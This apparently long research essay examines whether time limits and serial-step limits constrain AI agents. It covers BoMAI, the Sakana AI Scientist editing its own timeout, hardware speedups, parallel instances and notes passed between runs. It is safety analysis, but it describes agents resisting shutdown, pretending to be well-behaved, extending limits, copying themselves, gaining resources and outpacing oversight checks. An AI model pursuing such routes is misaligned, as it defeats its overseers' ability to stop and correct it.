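Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to enforce a short horizon by controlling the agent's surroundings. Their design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts m steps, and BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the reward for the current episode alone.

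If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A separate time limit ensures that no episode lasts forever. BoMAI therefore has both a horizon and an imposed stop. The room also prevents it from affecting the outside world during an episode. It could persuade the operator to do something outside later, but by then BoMAI will have already received all the rewards it cares about.

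This removes the reason to seek power outside the room, as long as BoMAI correctly understands what its reward is. Cohen and colleagues point out that the computer stores the reward in memory. BoMAI might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later tamper with that memory. If nobody has ever tampered with it, the number the operator typed and the number in memory have always been the same, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which one is its reward.

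The solution is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β penalises memory use more heavily. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, and BoMAI needs to do so only if it believes outside events could affect its current reward.

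Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1. They assume that every sufficiently accurate harmful theory needs more memory than the true one. In support, they found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is quite indirect evidence for a claim about an agent's theories of its own reward. The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before it settles, and the algorithm requires far too much computation to run.

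Even when the theorem applies, BoMAI has reasons to act strategically inside the room. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator wants to leave after step 60. BoMAI would lose up to 40 points if the operator left, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the episode ends, but not afterward. It also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

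### Fetching the coffee and filling the cauldron

BoMAI has an incentive to keep the operator in the room for the same reason that a chess machine has to stay on until its game ends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. If fetching the coffee takes five minutes, switching the robot off after two prevents it from succeeding, but switching it off after ten makes no difference to its goal.

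An agent has reason to resist being stopped before its horizon ends, which may be when people most want to stop it. Carlsmith notes that a system whose goals end with the episode can still pretend to be better behaved than it is, if people would otherwise shut it down or modify it partway through. In a long episode, this could look much like the planning of a system that wants long-term power.

The other remaining reason is the wish to be more certain of success. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick that has to fill a cauldron. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not. Once the cauldron looks full, the broomstick might be 99 per cent sure that it is. Adding more water or checking the level again might raise this to 99.9 per cent. The broomstick can never be completely certain, so there is always something more it could do.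 Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that uses enormous amounts of computation to repeatedly check a single maths problem.

A deadline limits how much checking fits into the run, but it gives the agent no reason to stop early. A penalty for effort can give it one. In the example above, the extra check raises the expected score by 0.009. If each check deducts 0.01 points, the agent does better by stopping, even with an hour left. The 95 per cent threshold described earlier would also make the check pointless.

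A short horizon can also make an agent more willing to take risks. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses an agent with a limited budget and a horizon of T steps. The best strategy is to seek risk when T is small, and to be neutral towards risk or avoid it as T becomes very large. In one example, the agent stops choosing a risky action somewhere between T = 100 and T = 200. Short horizons probably favour risk because an agent that runs out of budget loses only what it could have earned in its remaining steps, which is little when few remain.

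The paper treats this as a problem when the people who use the agent care about a longer period than the agent does. For example, an agent with ten minutes left might skip a backup, because a failure next week would not affect its score. The result describes the best strategy in a mathematical model, so we cannot infer from it what a language model will do when told it has 5,000 tokens left.

### Why an agent might extend its own limit

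If an agent's goals outlast its run, removing the limit can be worth a great deal to it. Suppose the agent does one unit of useful work an hour, its run lasts L hours, and it cares about work done over the next H hours. It can spend d hours on an attempt to remove the limit, which succeeds with probability q. If it doesn't try, it completes L units of work. If it tries, and failure costs only the time, it can expect to complete

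L − d + q(H − L)

The attempt is worthwhile when q(H − L) is greater than d. If the run lasts one hour, the horizon is 100 hours and the attempt takes half an hour, the chance of success only needs to be just over 0.5%. If the horizon is also one hour, H − L is zero and the attempt isn't worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed.

The threat of being stopped does little to change this. If a failed attempt ends the run immediately, the agent expects q(H − d) units of work from trying, so it needs about a one per cent chance of success to make trying worthwhile. If the operator cuts the run to half an hour, the agent needs only about half a per cent, because it has less ordinary work to lose. A tighter limit gives the agent less time to attempt anything, but it also weakens the threat of shutdown.

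Such an agent also has options besides extending its own run. It might leave a process running after the task ends, or give up its own run if other instances share its goal and can keep pursuing it.

This also applies to agents with modest goals. Carlsmith imagines training a model on maths problems with five minutes for each one. "Solve the problem" would be a natural goal for the model to learn, and the model might still care whether the problem gets solved after the five minutes are up. It might spend the time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, if it judged that this gave the best chance of a solution. Training would penalise the letter, since it earns no reward within five minutes. Training would have much less effect on a model that worked on the problem until time ran out and would have liked another five minutes.

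An early case that people often cite may involve this ordinary kind of goal. In August 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, a system that proposed machine-learning experiments, then wrote and ran the code for them. When an experiment exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

The system appears to have removed its own limit, but the timeout was in code that Sakana had asked it to edit, so it did not have to bypass any barrier. A human programmer whose test kept timing out might have changed the same line. The goal of finishing the experiment is enough to explain the edit, and nothing about the edit suggests that the system was planning for anything afterwards. Sakana could have prevented the edit by keeping the timer in software that the system had no permission to change. The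 system would then have had to make its code faster to finish within the original limit.

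## Wall-clock limits under faster hardware and more instances

Even if an agent cannot tamper with its timer, the amount it can do before time runs out may change. Carlsmith discusses short-term goals as a safety measure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He warns that the timespans "short enough to be safe" can change if an agent becomes able to do more in a given time, and that an extremely capable system might do a lot of harm even in a short time.

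Suppose an operator gives an agent one hour because the most worrying plan, breaking into another company's servers, would take it five. If the agent's hardware becomes ten times faster, the plan may take only half an hour, and the same one-hour limit would no longer prevent it.

This argument has three premises:

- The limit prevents the behaviour only because the behaviour takes too long.
- Faster hardware or extra instances let the agent do more in the same time.
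- The agent's own work takes up most of the time, rather than waiting for the outside world.

Drexler's translator is harmless at any speed because it has no means of acting. But a short run may be all that stops the agent organising a conference from misusing its credit card. For agents like this, the argument depends on how much faster they can get and how much of their time they spend waiting.

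### Faster than what?

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, uses the term "time compression" for the decrease in the time computers need to perform a task. He points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Speed matters because it lets more events of one kind fit between events of another kind, or changes which of two events happens first.

When the agent's work speeds up, the deadline stays the same, and the client's replies and the operator's checks take as long as before. More work therefore fits within the time limit, and a plan that would have finished after the deadline may now finish before it.

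The second effect can appear suddenly. Sandberg's example is cars. Computers in the 1990s could plan a route in about a minute, which was fast enough to be useful, but driving requires decisions within seconds. He dates the shift that made self-driving cars possible in natural environments to 2006, when computing became fast enough. Similarly, if a run is limited to one hour, a harmful plan cut from five hours to two still doesn't fit, but one cut from 70 minutes to 50 does. An operator who saw no change after several hardware upgrades could still be surprised by the next one.

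Computer hardware is still far from its physical speed limits. Sandberg estimates that the switches in current computers are about 100,000 times slower than the limit for ordinary matter.

### From clock speed to tokens per second

Comparisons between computers and brains often exaggerate how fast AI systems think. Carlsmith repeats one from Bostrom, in which neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second while a computer's clock can tick two billion times a second, or about ten million times as often. If that ratio applied to thinking, an AI system could do more than a thousand years of human thinking in an hour.

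*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post about AI chips, explains why the ratio does not apply. The clock on a typical AI chip ticks about once every nanosecond, but fetching a number from the chip's fastest shared memory takes about 30 ticks. Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and one such multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if it is to use the chip efficiently. A typical model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order. One token therefore takes at least

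200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At 20 milliseconds per token, the chip generates 50 tokens a second for each instance, and each token takes about 20 million clock ticks. The chip can work on many separate requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so it is much better at running many instances than at running one instance quickly.

Faster hardware can raise the figure of 50 tokens a second. A commenter on the post expected chips like those from Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, to reduce the delay drastically, and services running on Cerebras hardware have since done so.

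OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on this hardware that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. These figures imply a standard speed of roughly 54 tokens a second. In an hour, the model can generate a chain of about 190,000 tokens on the standard service and up to 2.7 million on the fast one. Switching to the fast service therefore lets an agent using the same model reason for up to 14 times as many tokens within the same one-hour limit.

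Other figures from 2026 show a similar gap. Digital Today reported in May that Artificial Analysis, a group that tests AI services, measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That was 23 times the median speed among services offering the model and 6.7 times the speed of the next fastest, which ran on ordinary AI chips. *The Sol Also Rises*, a July newsletter, put the fast modes of two other coding services at only about 100 and 150 tokens a second.

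Smaller models can run faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reported that a smaller version of its coding model generated more than 1,000 tokens a second. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI later said the model had passed 1,200 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A smaller model may be less capable, so the extra tokens may not produce more useful work.

These speeds include only the time spent generating text. If an agent spends half its time waiting for programs to run, making the model infinitely fast can at most double what the agent gets done.

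### Thirty copies thinking thirty times faster

Developers can speed up an agent and run more instances of it in parallel. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that 30 AI copies of each employee joined their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. This would increase the labour available for research 900-fold.

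With a one-day limit on a project, each copy could do 30 days of thinking, and the 30 copies together could do 900 days' worth. The longest chain of reasoning would grow only 30-fold, because running more copies does not speed up steps that depend on one another.

The researchers guessed that AI research might go between 2 and 20 times faster, not 900 times, and they stressed how unsure they were. Most of them named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle. In the scenario, the company had enough computers to run the copies, but computing power for experiments kept growing only at its recent rate. One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for computers.

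Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of which are spent waiting for experiments. Even with unlimited labour, it would still take at least 50 days, so it can go at most twice as fast. If only five days are spent waiting, it can go up to 20 times as fast. The researchers' range would therefore correspond to spending between a twentieth and a half of the time waiting, if the copies left the experiments unchanged. But the researchers expected the copies to improve the experiments by removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. Small experiments would gain the most, since writing the code is often the main work involved.

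These are guesses by five people, found through Forethought's own contacts and interviewed in March 2024. But even a doubling of speed, the lowest guess, would bring a 90-minute plan within a one-hour limit.

The interviews also suggest that an agent might respond to waiting by seeking more computing power. One researcher expected companies to use the new labour to obtain it, partly by having AI agents do paid work. Another thought the AI researchers could accumulate enough money and power to buy chip companies. Each extra machine is more valuable to an agent when waiting for machines is its main delay, so faster thinking can strengthen the reason to gain resources even though it does not speed up the experiments themselves.

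### Half a million lines in eleven days

A software project from May 2026 shows how much parallel instances can shorten work that involves little waiting. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude working at once, and finished in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, roughly 33 times as long.

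Together, the instances wrote 690 million tokens, an average of about 730 a second. A single instance at OpenAI's top speed of 750 tokens a second could write the same number in just under 11 days. A developer can therefore get the same quantity of text by running one fast instance or many slower ones. The instances could split this work because each of the code's 1,448 files could go to a different instance for a first translation.

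If all 64 instances had run throughout, each would have written only about 11 tokens a second. Fewer ran for much of the time, and those often had to wait. The computer's disk was too slow, so one search command could stop all reading and writing for minutes. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Early on, some instances disrupted one another's changes, and Sumner had to rewrite their instructions.

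Testing took up much of the schedule. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that code worked at first. Running the full test suite on six types of computer and fixing the failures took roughly the last six days.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Nobody did the rewrite by hand for comparison. The new version also introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. The task suited AI agents unusually well because Bun already had tests that did not depend on the programming language, with more than a million individual checks, so the instances could find out whether their code worked without waiting for a person.

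Still, these agents finished the work in 11 days. A small team of people could not have rewritten half a million lines in two weeks, but a two-week limit set on that basis would not have prevented the agents from doing so.

### Human hours and machine hours

Many people measure progress in AI by the length of task a system can complete, which is easily confused with how long the system runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and calls it the "time horizon". This is unrelated to how far ahead an agent's goals extend.

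To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first finds out how long skilled people take to complete each of its tasks, mostly by paying them to try. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. For GPT-5, released in 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

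According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so that figure does not mean that GPT-5 worked for 2 hours and 17 minutes. Agents often write a program in one attempt and have less to look up, so they take fewer actions, and many also write code faster. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the software around it.

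If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a one-hour limit gives it time for tasks that take a person five hours. The limit would not stop it from completing a task at GPT-5's time horizon, which would take the agent about 27 minutes.

Few measurements compare human time with machine time. METR's figure of "several times" compares one agent with one person on tasks the agent completed. Sumner's figure of about 33 compares up to 64 instances with an imagined team of three. Neither figure gives a general rate for converting a deadline into an amount of human work.

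Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI systems as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but considerably harder beyond that. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

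METR's measure also leaves out much of what parallel instances can do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A model with a time horizon of a few hours might therefore finish a very large project within a short wall-clock limit if the project divides into small enough parts.

A long time horizon is weak evidence of how well an AI can do work that depends on other people. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human tasks lasting months require collaboration.

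### What a time limit still rules out

External delay is waiting time that faster thinking cannot shorten. Let D be the external delay in a plan, S its longest chain of steps, and v the number of steps the agent takes per second. If enough instances are available for the rest of the work, then

max(S/v, D) ≤ time needed ≤ S/v + D

The lower figure applies if the agent can do all its thinking while it waits, and the upper figure if it can do none of it then. As v increases, S/v shrinks towards zero, but D stays the same.

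Suppose an agent spends ten hours planning an order for a server that takes three days to arrive. On hardware ten times faster, the planning takes an hour, but the server still arrives three days after the order. A limit of one afternoon prevents the agent from using that server during its run, however fast the agent becomes.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* describes a thought experiment about a sealed room in which a year passes for every day outside. Programmers with a long list of known faults to fix could make good use of it, but medical researchers could not run a trial there because the patients would be outside. Even someone reviewing published studies could get stuck on a missing number, because they could not email the author. Google's programmers might come out after one day outside had passed with a year's worth of new phone features, but other people would still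 have to test, review and distribute them.

Unlike people in such a room, a fast AI system can communicate with the outside world and work on something else until a reply comes. At 365 times normal speed, a one-second wait for a web page is like a six-minute wait, which is long enough to make progress on another task. An agent can also send a hundred requests at the start of its run and wait for all the answers at once. Although external delays limit how soon each plan can finish, they don't limit how many plans an agent can pursue.

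Physical work usually involves some delay. Sandberg describes the world as sluggish for a fast controller, because large machines take time to respond and a faster processor only spends more cycles waiting for them. Drexler's data centre is an extreme case. Some social processes are slow too. If a company gives new workers access to its bank account only after six months of good conduct, an agent has to wait six months however fast it runs.

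External delay depends on how an agent pursues a goal. Building a data centre takes months or years and buying a server takes days, while renting one may take minutes. An agent with no time to earn someone's trust might impersonate a person they already trust. To know whether a time limit rules out a result, an operator has to consider the fastest route to it, and a capable agent may find one the operator missed.

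People also often cause delays. An agent that needs approval before each payment cannot make the approver respond faster. The same thought experiment suggests this protection may not last. As AI tools get faster, human work takes up nearly all of the time left in a job, so companies that compete on speed have a growing reason to remove the human.

Checks that don't make an agent wait become weaker as the agent speeds up. If an operator checks the work every ten minutes, an agent writing 54 tokens a second produces about 32,000 tokens between checks. At 750 tokens a second, it produces 450,000. Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a computer and the people controlling it a "cybernetic gap".

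### Which of the six behaviours need to wait?

The table lists the six behaviours roughly in order of external delay, from least to most. The times are estimates for an agent that already has the access it needs.

| Behaviour | Fastest form and its external delay | Slower form that a short limit rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting one's goals | Ignoring a new instruction: none | Gaining influence over how developers train later versions |
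| Avoiding shutdown | Hiding an error: none | Making a company so dependent on the agent that nobody wants to stop it |
| Removing the limit | Changing a timer it can edit: none; persuading a client: minutes or hours | Getting a company to change its rules on how long agents may run |
| Making copies or successors | Starting instances on available machines: seconds or minutes | Building new machines to run them |
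| Improving one's abilities | Rewriting its own instructions or tools: seconds or minutes | Training a much larger model or developing new chips |
| Gaining resources | Renting servers: minutes | Waiting for deliveries or building a factory |

Some version of each of the six could happen within an afternoon. The Bun project includes harmless examples of two of them. Sumner divided the work among 64 instances soon after starting, and he improved how they worked by editing their instructions, without retraining the model. For example, the instances had been writing long comments to excuse poor workarounds, and a new rule for the instances that reviewed the code stopped this within a few hours. He made these changes on purpose, but an agent with access to the same controls could make them as quickly.

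The right-hand column contains many of the changes that would give an agent lasting power. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include taking control of factories, weakening human institutions and making people more reliant on AI systems. Even an agent that thought a million times faster could hardly complete any of these in an afternoon. But his examples also include hacking, lying about goals and making backup copies, which may involve almost no waiting. A backup copy could continue the slower plans after the original run ends.

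Operators can sometimes add external delay to the fast forms of a task. If a hosting company waits a full day before activating any new server, an agent limited to one afternoon cannot get a server from that company, whatever hardware the agent runs on. The wait also delays customers with legitimate urgent work, and it has little effect if the agent can rent a server from another company in two minutes.

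## Limits on serial steps

Faster hardware lets an agent do more within a time limit, but not within a limit on serial steps. Suppose an operator limits an agent to a chain of 100,000 tokens. The agent reaches the limit in about 31 minutes at 54 tokens a second and in a little over two minutes at 750 tokens a second, but the faster speed doesn't let it do any more reasoning.

Running extra instances doesn't let a chain of serial steps exceed its limit, as long as the operator counts the chain across all of them. Suppose the limit is 100,000 tokens, and one instance writes 60,000 and sends its conclusion to a second, which has written 10,000 of its own. If each instance has a separate counter, the second can still write 90,000 tokens, which would bring the chain to 150,000. More handovers could take it to a million. To prevent this, every message has to include the length of the longest chain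 that led to it, and an instance that reads the message has to continue from that number if it is higher than its own. The second instance would then continue from 60,000 and have 40,000 tokens left.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much extra processors can speed up a fixed job. If a fraction f of the work has to happen in order, and p instances share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

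1 / (f + (1 − f)/p)

Suppose a tenth of the work has to happen in order. Ten instances then finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times. Adding instances shrinks the time spent on the other nine-tenths towards zero, but the serial tenth takes as long as before, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold. The work-span law gives the same limit.

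This ceiling applies only to adding instances. *Practical scalability assesment for parallel scientific numerical applications* (2016) points out that a faster processor also speeds up the part that has to happen in order. A thousand instances on chips ten times faster could finish the job 99 times as fast.

A limit on serial steps can be very tight for one task and barely restrict another, because the largest job the agent can finish depends on f. If a tenth of the tokens must be generated serially, a limit of 100,000 steps allows a job of one million tokens. If only one token in 10,000 must be generated serially, the same limit allows a job of a billion tokens.

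### Teams of agents on sequential and divisible tasks

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to write code for 20 subtasks. In the most divisible version, 18 of the subtasks were independent, while in the most sequential version, 16 depended on each other. For five agents, the law gives a maximum speedup of about 3.6 in the first version and 1.2 in the second.

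On the sequential version, teams with subtasks assigned in advance were on average only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens. Teams that had to divide the work themselves did worse, with a median speed across all versions of 0.88 times that of a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, and some started a subtask before a teammate had finished the one it depended on.

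Splitting a sequential task can also make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each the same overall budget. Financial analysis divided naturally, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulation and operations. On that work, the best kind of team, in which one agent directed the others, scored 0.631, 81 per cent higher than the single agent's 0.349.

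On PlanCraft, which tests planning in Minecraft, the single agent scored 0.568 and the teams scored between 0.170 and 0.346, which is 39 to 70 per cent lower. In one example, the single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

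The single agent needed just three turns in that example, so a depth limit would hardly have affected it. The teams did badly largely because they used a fixed budget on messages. These results are good evidence that extra instances don't help with a sequential task, but little evidence of how tight a depth limit has to be. The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer models may coordinate better.

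### Time-lock puzzles

Amdahl's law takes f as given. Showing that a problem needs a long chain of serial steps is much harder, because someone may still find a way to divide the work.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between parallel and serial work with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different blanks at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so most of those people would have to wait. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more people.

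Liu and colleagues formally define parallel problems using circuits, which are networks of simple components. A problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a depth, or number of serial steps, that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so the depth might be 20 or 400 rather than a million. The number of components may grow only as a power of the input's size, since otherwise a giant table of answers could solve anything in very few steps. They call all other problems inherently serial, and think these include predicting collisions among many particles and making good decisions in sequence.

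Most experts believe that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. The definition also concerns the hardest cases and exact answers, but an agent may face only easier cases or need only an approximate answer.

Cryptographers have tried to create problems of this kind on purpose. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a puzzle meant to keep a message unreadable until a chosen date. The solver must square a number, divide by a large number n, keep the remainder, and square that, over and over. Starting from 2 with n = 77, the results are 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each squaring needs the previous remainder, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Making people search for a secret key would not work, because a thousand computers can try a thousand keys at once.

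The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut. Squaring t times raises the starting number to the power 2ᵗ. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and get the answer almost at once. Real puzzles use an n too large for anyone else to factor. Even then, Rivest and colleagues claim only that repeated squaring "seems" to be sequential.

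In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings for the anniversary of his laboratory at MIT. A computer of the time did about 3,000 squarings a second and would have needed nearly 850 years, but Rivest allowed for faster hardware and meant the puzzle to take 35. His *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* reports that Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three years and three months of computing. Another group took two months with a chip configured for the job. Rivest's estimate in years was badly wrong because hardware improved much faster than he expected. His count of squarings was still correct, so a limit of 40 trillion would have stopped both solvers halfway.

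### Layers, tokens and written reasoning

A language model can perform only a limited number of serial steps for each token it produces, because it passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, one after another. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so the model can return a result to the bottom layer only by writing it as a token and reading it again. Researchers call reasoning written out this way a chain of thought.

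Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can do before it has to write a token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds ranged from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. If the largest model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, its chain can be up to about 11.7 million operations long.

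*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without written reasoning, such a model can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T components can solve.

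The number of chain-of-thought steps, T, has to be fairly large, though. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds real power on sequential problems. For an input of a million tokens, logarithmic growth gives about 20 steps and proportional growth gives about a million.

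These theorems describe what a model could compute, which it may not learn to do in training. But Li and colleagues also trained models on several tasks, including the repeated squaring used in time-lock puzzles. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed many layers or failed.

A longer chain does not always help in practice, but on some tasks it does better than many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes problems about connections in networks where matching one long chain takes exponentially many short ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a Gemma 3 model did better on tasks with many steps when it reasoned in writing than when it used the same number of tokens on many short answers and took a majority vote.

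On ordinary maths problems, however, the evidence suggests that parallel attempts work better than a longer serial chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that splitting 16,000 tokens among parallel attempts gave about 22 per cent more accuracy than making a model extend a single chain. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that models often repeat their earlier answers when they try to build on them. A limit on serial steps hinders an agent little on problems like these, so it also gives little protection against harmful tasks that resemble them.

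Operators also need to know how much depth each token contains. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that depth per token has grown slowly in models whose designs are public, and that developers have mostly added depth through longer written reasoning. But some newer designs feed a model's internal state back into it without producing text. If a model makes 50 of these hidden passes for each token it writes, a limit on written tokens allows about 50 times the intended depth. The paper mentions press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may run its layers in a loop, although OpenAI's chief scientist says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

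Training can also teach a model to do in a single pass what it used to write out as several steps. The model then does more work in 100,000 tokens, even though its design has not changed.

### Research that happens in rounds

Improving an AI system usually means running an experiment, studying the result and choosing the next experiment. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers how far extra researchers can speed this up, using the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers work on it, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

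Researchers can't try every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. They have to use early results to decide what to try next, and a training run also contains computations that depend on earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine their results.

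Better tools can reduce the number of rounds. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and asks what happens if AI systems take over AI research and their numbers grow rapidly. If the tools improve as fast as the research effort grows, progress could keep accelerating, as standard economic models predict. If they improve more slowly, progress might accelerate more slowly or settle at a higher steady rate. He notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve. One way to find out is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and measure their progress over a fixed period.

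Suppose an agent is improving its own program, and each round of experiments takes 10,000 tokens of analysis and planning. A limit of 100,000 serial steps stops it after ten rounds, though it could still test a thousand changes at once within each round. The limit would therefore restrict improvements that build on one another much more than improvements the agent can find by testing many changes at once. It is also one of the few limits that would still restrict improvements that build on one another if the agent obtained a thousand times as many machines.

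### Behaviours that need depth and behaviours that need breadth

Making copies takes very few serial steps. If launching ten copies takes 500 tokens, and every copy launches ten more, there are over a million copies after six rounds, and the longest serial chain is 3,000 tokens. The copies would still need machines to run on.

Many ways of gaining resources need just as few serial steps. An agent could check a million servers for one known weakness, using 1,000 tokens for each. The total is a billion tokens, but the checks don't depend on each other, so the longest serial chain is barely over 1,000 tokens. Sending 100,000 people a personal request for money might take 500 tokens per message, and the messages can also be written in parallel. The quickest forms of the other behaviours, such as hiding an error or editing a timer, also need very few serial steps.

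More ambitious versions of these behaviours do need many serial steps. Suppose the agent translating the manual tries to persuade a hosting company's staff to give it free servers. Each message depends on the last reply, and the agent uses 2,000 tokens of reasoning before sending one. Under a limit of 100,000 serial tokens, it has to stop after 50 messages. The limit would also restrict an agent breaking into a series of systems if it had to get into each one to learn how to reach the next.

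Theory gives some support to the idea that long plans need long chains of serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a standard form of planning, in which each action changes what the agent can do next, is among the problems that experts believe shallow circuits can't solve. But this concerns finding the best plan in the hardest cases, and the agent might still get its servers with a crude plan.

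Extra instances can also help an agent find a plan that is short enough. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that starts several complete plans at once and stops when the fastest one finishes. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of finding a plan that fits within the limit, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one. Copies of the same model would probably do worse, because, as Trammell notes, they tend to share biases.

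### Notes for the next run

An agent that reaches its limit can write down what it has learned, and the next run can continue from there. Suppose each run may use 100,000 serial steps and spends 10,000 of them reading and writing notes. Fifty runs could then do 4.5 million steps of useful work in sequence. The limit on each run would make the project about 11 per cent longer but would not prevent it.

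An agent doesn't need a hidden motive to leave notes that outlast its run. Developers already build agents that save memories or replace a long conversation with a summary so that the agents can keep working. An agent that cares about nothing after its run has no reason of its own to leave notes, but it will probably still leave them if that is part of the task.

Sheffield and colleagues restart the count of serial steps at every piece of ordinary text because they want to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. By this measure, a hundred runs linked by readable notes have no more depth than one. A count meant to limit how far a project can go has to continue through the notes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that memories people can't read leave the depth unbounded unless someone counts how often the model runs or writes to its memory. They suspect that even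 those counts would be too high to be reassuring.

For a depth limit to hold, an operator would have to count:

- every token on the longest chain, and every hidden pass if the model makes them;
- the steps of any program the agent runs, because a single tool call could start a program that squares a number a trillion times;
- the chain behind everything the agent reads, including files, saved memories, messages from other AI systems and text that a person has copied from an earlier run.

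Counting the serial steps behind everything an agent reads would quickly get in the way of ordinary work. If agents have been improving a company's software for a year, the software may be the product of a chain of billions of steps, and a new agent would exceed its limit as soon as it opened the first file. The operator could reset the count whenever a person reviews and approves the work. The limit would then control how far agents can go between reviews, but it would depend on the reviewer understanding what they approve.

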